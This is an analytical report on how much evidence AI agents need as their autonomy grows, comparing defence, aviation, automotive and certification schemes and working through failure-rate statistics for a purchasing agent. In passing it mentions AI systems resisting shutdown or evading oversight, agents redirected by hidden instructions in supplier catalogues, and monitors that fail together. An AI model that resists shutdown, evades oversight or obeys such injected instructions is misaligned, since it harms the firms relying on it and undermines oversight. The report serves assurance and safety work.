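A second provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), comes closer to linking evidence with what an AI system does. It creates a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, including test procedures, performance standards and documentation. The team must also identify assessment levels "based on ultimate use case-based risk". An agent that spends money on its own could reasonably get a higher level than the same model drafting memos, because spending money is riskier. But the act doesn't define the quoted phrase, and Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should have given more guidance on what these assessments should consider.

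The work has four deadlines:

- 1 June 2026 for setting up the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on each area of AI use
- 1 June 2027 for the assessment framework
- 1 January 2028 for assessing every major AI system.

As of December 2026, only the first of these dates had passed. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, but it doesn't have to publish anything.

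*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) discusses the NDAA's assessment duties alongside the January memo's "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", which aims to get new models into use within about a month of their release. The deadline for the framework is more than 510 days after the act passed, so the Pentagon may replace a model several times before the team agrees on how to assess it.

The definition of a "major" system creates another gap. To qualify, a system must already be in operational use, have at least 500 users a year within the department, and affect an important information system. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people. Autonomy makes this worse, because a more autonomous agent needs fewer users. An assistant that helped 600 Pentagon buyers draft orders would meet the user threshold, but an agent that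 placed the same orders with six people watching would not, even though far more would depend on its judgment.

Section 1533 doesn't require outside assessors. It also doesn't explicitly require a new assessment for a new tool or wider permissions, although the team could write such a rule, since the framework must include "time periods for validating" models.

A draft of the next year's NDAA, as summarised by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Defense Secretary determine whether an advanced AI system poses an unacceptable risk to human control, for instance because it has shown that it can resist shutdown or evade oversight. Unlike sections 1513 and 1533, that amendment singles out evidence about how a system behaves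 towards the people in charge of it.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence has kept AI separate from its cyber certification. Its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), governs how the ministry's teams develop, buy and use AI. It applies five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility, understanding and reliability. Teams must consider safety, security and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are responsible for making sure they do.

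JSP 936 is broader than section 1513 because it covers whether the AI works properly as well as whether somebody could steal it. The effort it requires depends on the risk of the particular use, so more could be demanded of an autonomous system, but the directive relies on judgment rather than the numbered levels of a certification scheme. The ministry is also mostly checking itself. JSP 936 applies to suppliers through the requirements the ministry's team puts in the contract, so a firm could hold the highest DCC certificate without having shown anybody that its AI is dependable.

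### Who may limit what an agent does?

All these schemes assume that someone has the right to limit an agent's authority. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court after disagreeing about who that should be. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

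A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A month before the appeals ruling, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

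The government's concern has some basis in assurance, because the buyer's evidence may no longer apply if the developer can change the model after the buyer has tested it. The usual remedy is to test again after each change, as Feng and colleagues propose. Shutting the developer out can make faults harder to correct and misuse harder to notice, because the developer is often best placed to do both.

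The dispute also shows a weakness in autonomy certificates. A third party would issue the certificate to the developer, but the buyer decides how to run the agent. If a certificate set the ceiling at Level 3 and a powerful buyer insisted on Level 5, the developer could refuse to sell, but Anthropic's experience suggests that refusing can be expensive. A ceiling is much easier to enforce when the buyer wants it, as the Pentagon did when it wrote CMMC levels into its own contracts.

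### Which schemes connect autonomy to evidence

| Scheme | Does it grade autonomy? | Does it grade evidence? | Does it connect the two? | Who checks? | What forces a new check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificates | Yes, five levels | No | Only by suggestion | A third party | A change to the agent or its environment |
| Agentic Trust Framework | Yes, four levels | Yes, through its promotion gates | Yes | The company running the agent | A promotion or a significant incident |
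| AI Assurance Levels | No | Yes, four levels | No | Outside auditors | A material change, plus regular reviews |
| White House accord | No | No | No | An auditor the company hires | No published trigger |
| NDAA section 1513 | No | No, it scales security with the risk of theft or tampering | No | Not settled | Not settled |
| NDAA section 1533 | No | Yes, but the levels don't exist yet | Possibly, through the risk of the use | The Pentagon | Not settled |
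| JSP 936 | No numbered scale | No numbered scale | Only through judgments of risk | Mostly the ministry | Review throughout the system's life |

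## How do aviation, weapons and car standards scale evidence with machine control, and where did that fail?

Standards for weapons, cars and aircraft tied evidence to machine control long before AI agents came into use. They set the amount of evidence required by both how little chance people have to catch a machine's mistakes and how much harm those mistakes could do.

### Weapons software: control crossed with severity

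The US military's main safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012). For hardware, engineers rate a hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. They can't estimate that likelihood for software, because each program is largely unique and has no history of failures, so they use the amount of control the software has instead.

Severity has four categories. Any one outcome listed in a row is enough to put a hazard in that category, and the standard also has criteria for environmental damage.

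| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | An injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

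Engineers then choose one of five control categories. The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to step in, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
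| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

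The index sets the minimum work. Unlike CMMC levels, lower numbers are stricter:

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 2:** do the same, but without analysing the code.
- **Index 3:** analyse the requirements and architecture, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 4:** carry out safety testing only.
- **Index 5:** do nothing more, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

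The level of control matters most in the critical column, where moving from influential to autonomous changes the index from 4 to 1. In the negligible column, the index is the same for all software that has any safety role. The military therefore doesn't require deep analysis of a program just because it runs unsupervised.

A programme may skip the required work, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 or low for index 4. The programme manager must decide, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or ask the proper authority to accept the risk. The same rule would be useful for AI agents. A supplier that hadn't tested its purchasing agent couldn't treat the absence of bad results as evidence of safety, and a named person would have to accept the risk of leaving it untested.

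### The same program, from advising to acting

Ships can put out an engine-room fire by flooding the room with carbon dioxide, which may kill anybody still inside. Suppose a program reads heat and smoke sensors and estimates whether there is a fire. The program stays the same, but the navy could connect it to the gas system in four ways:

| Arrangement | Control category | Index | Work added |
|---|---|---|---|
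| The program shows its estimate to an officer, who has separate alarms and decides whether to release the gas | 4 | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth testing |
| The program prepares a release, but an officer must complete it with a key, and independent safeguards can block it | 3 | 2 | Analysis of the design |
| The program releases the gas after a one-minute alarm, during which an independent safeguard can stop it | 2 | 1 | Analysis of the code |
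| The program releases the gas at once | 1 | 1 | None |

The required evidence increases even though the program stays the same, but it stops increasing just before the most dangerous step, the removal of the one-minute alarm. That step takes away the last chance to save somebody, yet the navy doesn't have to do any more analysis because the program is already at index 1, the strictest level.

The standard also ranks ways of reducing a risk. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by a safer design, engineered safeguards, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment for critical and catastrophic hazards. Instructing a buyer to read each order carefully is a safeguard of this weakest type, while a payment system that rejects orders above £10,000 is an engineered one.

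Although it was written for other uses, the matrix gives a sensible answer when one purchasing agent has more autonomy and another does more dangerous work. Under grant D, an agent with a monthly budget of £200,000 could cause a marginal loss before anybody could step in, which gives index 3. An agent that only drafts orders for flight-critical bolts counts as influential if later inspections would catch a wrong grade. Because a wrong bolt could kill people, this agent also gets index 3. If the inspections were unreliable and the buyer was the main safeguard, the drafting agent would need a stricter index than the spending agent.

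The military has amended the standard but hasn't replaced it. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the current version. The tables here come from the 2012 text. DeLuca (2024) reported in a presentation that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare MIL-STD-882F in stages if the voting members of a joint working group recommended a revision and the responsible council approved it.

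The code analysis that Index 1 requires would give less confidence in an AI model than it gives in ordinary software. It works well for the part of a purchasing agent that enforces spending limits, but it reveals little about the agent's AI model. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training, and the code that runs it is much the same whether it buys well or badly.

### Cars: could the driver recover?

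The car industry's standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, measures human control more directly. Engineers rate each hazard on how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid harm. The last rating, called controllability, is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could normally avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

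The three ratings together set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least demanding) to D. If a fault could kill and the situation is common, a C1 rating gives level B, C2 gives level C and C3 gives level D.

Suppose a fault makes the steering pull towards the next lane. If drivers have their hands on the wheel and nearly all of them correct it in time, the manufacturer has to meet level B. If the car drives itself while the owner watches a film, few owners would react in time, and the manufacturer has to meet level D. As in the ship example, the equipment and the injury are the same and only the person's role has changed.

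Controllability improves on the military's categories because it concerns whether people would succeed, not just whether the design lets them try. A purchasing scheme could similarly base the required evidence on the share of bad orders that buyers catch. But ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed and still does something dangerous, such as a camera system that classifies a white lorry as sky. A purchasing agent that picks the wrong bolts is closer to the second problem.

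*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how defence projects could use the car standard to help meet the military one, partly because the military standard gives little detail about which measures suit each level of risk.

### European aviation: more objectives as the user's authority shrinks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in adapting this approach to machine learning. The second issue of its AI concept paper, from 2024, grades a system by how much authority the system leaves to the user. Either one has authority if it can make decisions without the other's approval.

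| AI level | What the AI does | Authority the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts, while the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, while the user can still step into every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
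| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon at any time is level 2A. The purchasing agent under grant A would be level 1B. Grant B falls near the boundary between 1B and 2A, because the buyer makes the decision but the agent carries it out. EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level, so a cautious supplier would choose 2A. Under grants C and D, nobody can intervene in each order before it goes out, so the agent is level 3.

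EASA also answers the Defense Science Board's objection that one system can be at several levels at once. The highest level counts, and it stays fixed even if the automation varies during a flight. To avoid exaggerating the system's autonomy, applicants classify the main tasks it shares with its user and shouldn't break the system into tiny functions that nobody was supposed to supervise.

The level then helps determine which of EASA's objectives an applicant must meet. Each objective applies from level 1A, 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. The objectives include testing whether the model stays reliable in adverse conditions, detecting inputs outside the range it was designed for, and warning users of unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

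EASA treats the criticality of the component separately. Depending on criticality, meeting an objective may be optional, required, or required with independence, which in aviation generally means that someone other than the developer checks the work. A 1A system that only presents information can still be safety-critical and need strong evidence. EASA has thus kept both of the military standard's dimensions but replaced its single index with a long list of objectives.

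More evidence doesn't always earn approval. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in the most critical components, which for airborne equipment are those at assurance levels A and B. Its reasons are that experience with the guidance is limited and that there is still no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. A scheme for AI agents could likewise keep its top level closed until someone works out what would count as adequate proof.

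The second issue covered only levels 1 and 2, and only models that don't change after approval. It also excluded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and level 3, including operations with no user present. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

The binding rules are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, which sets out general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. So the European framework contains only proposed rules for agents like those under grants A and B, and only draft guidance for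 those under C and D.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested a simpler rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the company relies on the output without that check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. Applied to purchasing, this rule would exempt an agent if a buyer checks its drafts line by line against the parts list, but not if the buyer only skims them before clicking "approve".

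### Boeing gave MCAS more authority but kept its rating

All these methods depend on someone rating the system correctly and rating it again when its authority changes. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known case where that didn't happen. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Civil aviation rules scale evidence with the severity of a failure. In broad terms, a "major" failure may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The rules also forbid any design in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure. The severity rating that engineers give a function early in a design therefore determines how much analysis and backup equipment it needs.

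The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. The company rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major".

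In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original limit and about half of the stabiliser's nose-down range. Boeing kept the system's rating at "major". The software still took its reading from one sensor, as Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* notes.

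Even 2.5 degrees understates the change, because that limit applied to each activation and not to the total, like the purchasing agent's per-order limit under grant C. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. On the first flight that crashed, it did so more than twenty times.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in 2019 that the change hadn't triggered another safety assessment because it didn't affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, cruising at high speed. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the inspector general they didn't. An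 international panel of regulators found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

The failure occurred because nothing triggered a reassessment. The FAA considered whether a change affected the most critical phase of flight, but it should also have considered whether the software could now do more by itself. MIL-STD-882E requires programmes to keep safety staff informed of changes to software, users and missions, and to have the risk accepted again if it turns out to be higher. That rule helps only if somebody recognises that the risk has risen. Requiring reassessment whenever a system gains authority makes the need for it harder to miss. If a supplier raises its purchasing agent's automatic-approval threshold from £500 to £5,000, nobody needs to judge whether the change is significant before reopening the rating.

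A trigger might not have saved the MAX, because the original rating already depended on Boeing's doubtful assumption that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a November 2012 email about a simulator session in which Boeing pilots took more than ten seconds. Another employee had reacted faster in one of the sessions but thought the question needed more analysis. Boeing used these simulator tests to help justify the hazard category.

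Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong, and that these assumptions had made relying on a single sensor appear acceptable. If Boeing had reassessed MCAS in 2016 with the same assumptions, it might have again given the stronger version a hazard rating of "major". A useful reassessment has to test people as well as software, under the alarms and confusion that a real failure would cause.

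The reassessment must also go to someone who can object. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) summarises a congressional investigation that blamed poor technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of transparency and weak FAA oversight. The investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. Boeing employees also did some of the certification work for the FAA, which gave them a conflict of interest.

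Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose is too high. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a command from the crew, including how those systems can fail.

### Driver assistance: the manufacturer declares the level

With cars, the problem starts earlier, because the manufacturer chooses the automation level that decides which rules apply. The engineering body SAE International defines these levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the driving while it is switched on, although at Level 3 the driver must take over when prompted.

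Under SAE's standard, these levels are assigned rather than measured, and they reflect how the manufacturer intends customers to use the feature. A car that can drive across a city without help is still at Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for constant supervision.

That is reasonable for describing a design, but it creates a bad incentive when regulators use the level to decide how much evidence to require. California requires a permit to test or deploy cars at Level 3 and above, but not cars with Level 2 features. Companies that test cars under a permit must report collisions and how often the automation disengages. In late 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 and therefore didn't make its cars autonomous under the state's rules.

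Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, declared its Drive Pilot system Level 3. California gave it a permit in 2023 for certain motorways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla had no such permit, but its customers could use a feature that handled junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Unlike Tesla, Mercedes let drivers look away from the road, but its system had to pass the stricter approval process even though its use was more restricted.

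In January 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the rules applied, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. Six months later it accused the company of false advertising, arguing that names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" suggested that the cars could drive themselves.

An administrative judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding, put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and that the department would not suspend the company's licences.

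Tesla denied misleading anybody. It said that it tells drivers to stay attentive and that the features don't make the car autonomous, and it defended its advertising as protected speech. After the December decision, it pointed out that no customer had complained in the case. Tesla also has a good argument that the features are Level 2, because SAE's definition puts features that require constant supervision at that level.

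The department made Tesla change what it told customers, but the case didn't change the Level 2 classification or the evidence that came with it. Because Tesla declared its own level, it could present its product to the regulator as closely supervised while its marketing, in the judge's view, suggested to buyers that it needed no supervision. This doesn't prove that Tesla chose Level 2 to avoid the permit rules, but any manufacturer, however honest, would have an incentive to do so.

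Manufacturers that declare a low level of automation still face some rules. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required them to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after the regulator found that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. But both measures take effect after cars are on the road, while a permit requires evidence beforehand.

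A supplier of AI agents could exploit the same rule. It could declare that its purchasing agent works under grant B because a buyer must approve every order, even if the buyer approves three hundred an hour. EASA's approach is harder to exploit because applicants must justify the level they choose and assume the higher one when in doubt. An assessor could also compare the declared level with the agent's settings, its order logs and the supplier's advertising. A brochure promising "hands-free purchasing", for example, would count against a level that depends on human approval.

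### Common Criteria: buyers mistook thoroughness for security

Buyers can misread a Common Criteria level even when the evaluator assigns it correctly, because the level reflects how rigorous the evaluation was, not how ambitious the product's security claims were. The vendor normally writes those claims in a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions in which people will use it.

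Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed at level 4 in 2002. The security requirements behind that certificate assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile, and covered only casual or accidental attempts to get around the controls. Less than a year later, the Blaster worm spread over the internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The evaluators may not have made a mistake, since they examined the product fairly thoroughly, but the claims they checked left out most of what an internet-connected computer would face.

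But "level 4" looks like a security score, and it was easy to put in a tender. A buyer would probably prefer a level 4 firewall to a level 2 firewall, even if the level 4 vendor had claimed protection against fewer attacks. Vendors had a reason to pay for evaluation at a higher level on a narrow set of claims, because the number was more visible than the security target.

MIL-STD-882E explicitly warns against a similar mistake. Its software matrix looks like its risk matrix, but the standard states that the software matrix "is not an assessment of risk". An index of 1 means that the software needs the most analysis, and software that has been analyzed may still be dangerous.

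The US moved away from the levels around 2010. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the government body that runs the country's Common Criteria evaluations, found that results were hard to compare and repeat. Each vendor had made its own claims, and laboratories had a lot of discretion over how to test them. Higher levels also took more time and money, much of which went into documents about the design.

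The partnership replaced the levels with protection profiles. A profile covers one type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones, and sets out the threats, the required functions and the tests. Every firewall then has to pass the same tests, so a buyer can tell what a certificate means without reading the vendor's security target. In 2014 the countries that recognise each other's certificates adopted part of this approach. Their agreement had covered general evaluations up to level 4. It now covers evaluations against jointly written profiles, and other evaluations only up to level 2.

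Protection profiles have drawbacks too. Experts must write one for each type of product and update it as attacks change, which is difficult when the technology is new. A fixed list of tests may also be shallower than open-ended investigation, and vendors can design their products to pass it. European countries still recognise each other's higher-level certificates for smart cards. These products are similar, the attacks on them are well known, and specialist laboratories try to break the chips. The levels work better for smart cards because evaluators and buyers largely agree on what a card must withstand.

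For AI agents, a certificate stating only "assurance level 3" would repeat the old mistake. A profile for purchasing agents could require the agent to resist hidden instructions in supplier catalogues, forged approvals and attempts to split large orders, and could describe how testers should try each one. The profile would also have to name the grant of autonomy that the testers examined. Otherwise, an agent that passed every test while drafting orders for a buyer would keep the same certificate in a job where it spends money on its own.

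## How much testing would each step up in authority need?

Some standards demand more evidence when people have less chance to intervene, but they rarely specify how many successful trials are enough. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires both the number of test scenarios and the pass mark to rise with an agent's autonomy level, but leaves engineers to set the values. A supplier can calculate a minimum number of trials from the loss it is willing to accept.

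### What a clean run rules out

Suppose the purchasing agent gets a proportion p of its orders wrong, and each test order is an independent trial. The agent gets one order right with probability 1 − p, and n orders in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a fluke. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set the probability of the run to 5%:

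(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 test orders without a failure, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, because an agent that failed 1% of the time or more would get through all 300 orders at most about one time in twenty.

Short runs rule out very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an agent with ten clean approvals could still have a failure rate of 25.9%. (The shortcut gives 30%, because p is no longer small.)

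The number of trials needed also rises quickly with each failure. To show with 90% confidence that a system fails less than 5% of the time, testers need 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 132 with three, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). The supplier has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. If it instead adjusts the agent and restarts the test after each failure, an agent whose failure rate stays at exactly 5% has a better than even chance of completing a run with no failures within 14 attempts.

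### From acceptable loss to a number of trials

The supplier's expected yearly loss is the number of actions, times the failure rate, times the share of failures that oversight misses, times the loss from each one. Setting that equal to the loss the supplier will accept gives:

tolerable failure rate = acceptable loss per year ÷ (actions per year × loss per failure × share of failures that oversight misses)

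Dividing 3 by this rate gives the number of clean trials needed. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 orders a year and the supplier will accept losing £10,000 a year to its mistakes. Under grant B, a bad order costs £2,000, and the buyer who approves orders catches nine in ten bad orders. Under grant C, a bad order also costs £2,000, but people reading the reports catch only half of them in time to cancel. Under grant D, a failure might be a poor contract that costs £20,000, and nobody catches it in time.

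| Grant | Loss per failure | Share missed | Tolerable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from live orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | £2,000 | 10% | 1 in 200 | 600 | 3 weeks |
| C | £2,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 16 weeks |
| D | £20,000 | 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 6 years |

C needs five times as many trials as B only because it has less oversight. D needs twenty times as many as C because each failure costs ten times as much and nobody stops it. These figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a rushed buyer under grant B catches only half of the bad orders, B needs 3,000 trials, the same as C.

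The cost of an error can affect how much testing is needed more than the authority granted does. If the agent under grant B orders flight-critical bolts and a bad order costs £1 million, the supplier needs 300,000 clean trials, five times as many as for grant D, even though the buyer still catches nine errors in ten.

The time in the last column doesn't depend on how busy the agent is, because an agent with twice as many orders needs twice as many clean trials but completes them twice as fast. The required length of the live trial, in years, is 3 × loss per failure × share missed ÷ acceptable yearly loss.

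Good agents will often fail these tests. An agent that errs once in 2,000 orders has half the error rate that grant C allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 orders without an error. The supplier needs either an agent with an error rate far below the limit or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Eight weeks of probation

The Agentic Trust Framework promotes agents to its top level after eight weeks at the level below, if they pass its other gates. An agent that takes 200 actions every day completes 11,200 in that time. If none of them is a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 11,200, or about 1 in 3,700.

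The agent will take 73,000 actions in a year, so a rate of 1 in 3,700 would mean nearly 20 serious failures. If each cost £20,000, the supplier would lose about £390,000, 39 times what it had agreed to accept. On the figures in the table, eight weeks of testing is long enough for grant B but not for C or D.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by considering an observer who starts with no knowledge of the software. After any period without a failure, that observer should give only even odds that the software will run for another period of the same length without one. By their formula, an agent that has run for eight weeks without a failure has about a 13% chance of getting through the next year without one.

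A clean record may also reflect the work of the people who review the agent's drafts. If buyers reject the bad drafts and the firm counts only the orders that went out, the record measures how well the agent and its buyers perform together. *Scan the Skill* points out that the firm needs to know how often the agent fails without review, because promotion removes the reviewer. The supplier therefore has to score each draft as the agent wrote it, before a buyer corrects it.

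### Why the real requirement is larger

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but an agent's trials rarely are. If most of its 11,200 actions were reorders of the same 300 items, the supplier may have learned little more than it would have from 300 independent trials, which would not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed that failures can cluster tightly. They gave three small models maths word problems and varied the names and numbers. In a juggling problem, about 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Similarly, a purchasing agent might handle every order correctly except those in one unusual unit of measurement, and a million test orders would not reveal the fault if none of them used that unit.

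Conditions also change, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting should count in another. In its worked example, the assessor starts 80% confident in the car, and 200 clean scenarios in the new setting raise that to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%. More old evidence hardly helps after that, because the assessor's initial assumptions limit how far it can raise confidence.

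Dishonest suppliers are a worse problem, because they don't pick their tricks at random. If one hidden instruction in a hundred works on the agent, a supplier who finds it will use it every time, and the failure rate on that supplier's orders could go from 1% to 100%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined statistical certification against attackers who adapt. The method was supposed to certify at least 80% of clean cases, but it never certified anything, which is the only reason it gave no false assurance.

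A new model resets the count, just as it can invalidate the autonomy certificates that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes. If the supplier replaces the agent's model every three months, no model can collect more than three months of live evidence, but grant C needs nearly four months and grant D needs six years.

Many copies of an agent can also fail together. If 1,000 firms run the same purchasing agent and a popular supplier adopts a catalogue format that the agent misreads, they could all place bad orders on the same afternoon. At £2,000 each, that one fault would cost £2 million. Each firm's own calculation might be right on average, but an insurer or a regulator couldn't rely on good results at some firms to offset losses at others.

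Safeguards can also fail together. A monitor that misses one bad order in 100 and a buyer who misses one in ten would together miss one in 1,000 only if their errors were independent. An order that looks normal to the monitor probably looks normal to the buyer, and in the worst case the buyer catches none of the bad orders the monitor misses. *R-BED* (2026) treats such controls as possibly correlated unless a test with both degraded shows otherwise.

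### The limits for very rare failures

Aviation ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered flight software that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a test would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure on a single computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

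Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

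Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme target takes only 1.3 years to test. A purchasing agent is much closer to this case than flight software is. Its owner can simulate a year of orders in a day or so instead of waiting six years to collect 60,000 trials.

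Somebody still has to decide whether each order was right. At two minutes per order, checking 60,000 would take 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Automatic checks can confirm prices and quantities with little effort, but they may not reveal that the agent chose an unsuitable supplier.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A pass-or-fail test discards information, because a task the agent nearly got wrong counts the same as an easy one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability, however small, that the model will respond badly to each test question. The ten highest probabilities tend to lie on a straight line when plotted on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extending that line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

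The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They also had some success with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, though a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

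The forecast assumes that the questions people ask later will resemble those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They show that this can happen whenever the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of input. No forecaster can correct for inputs it has no information about, so they propose training the model itself to fail more predictably. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

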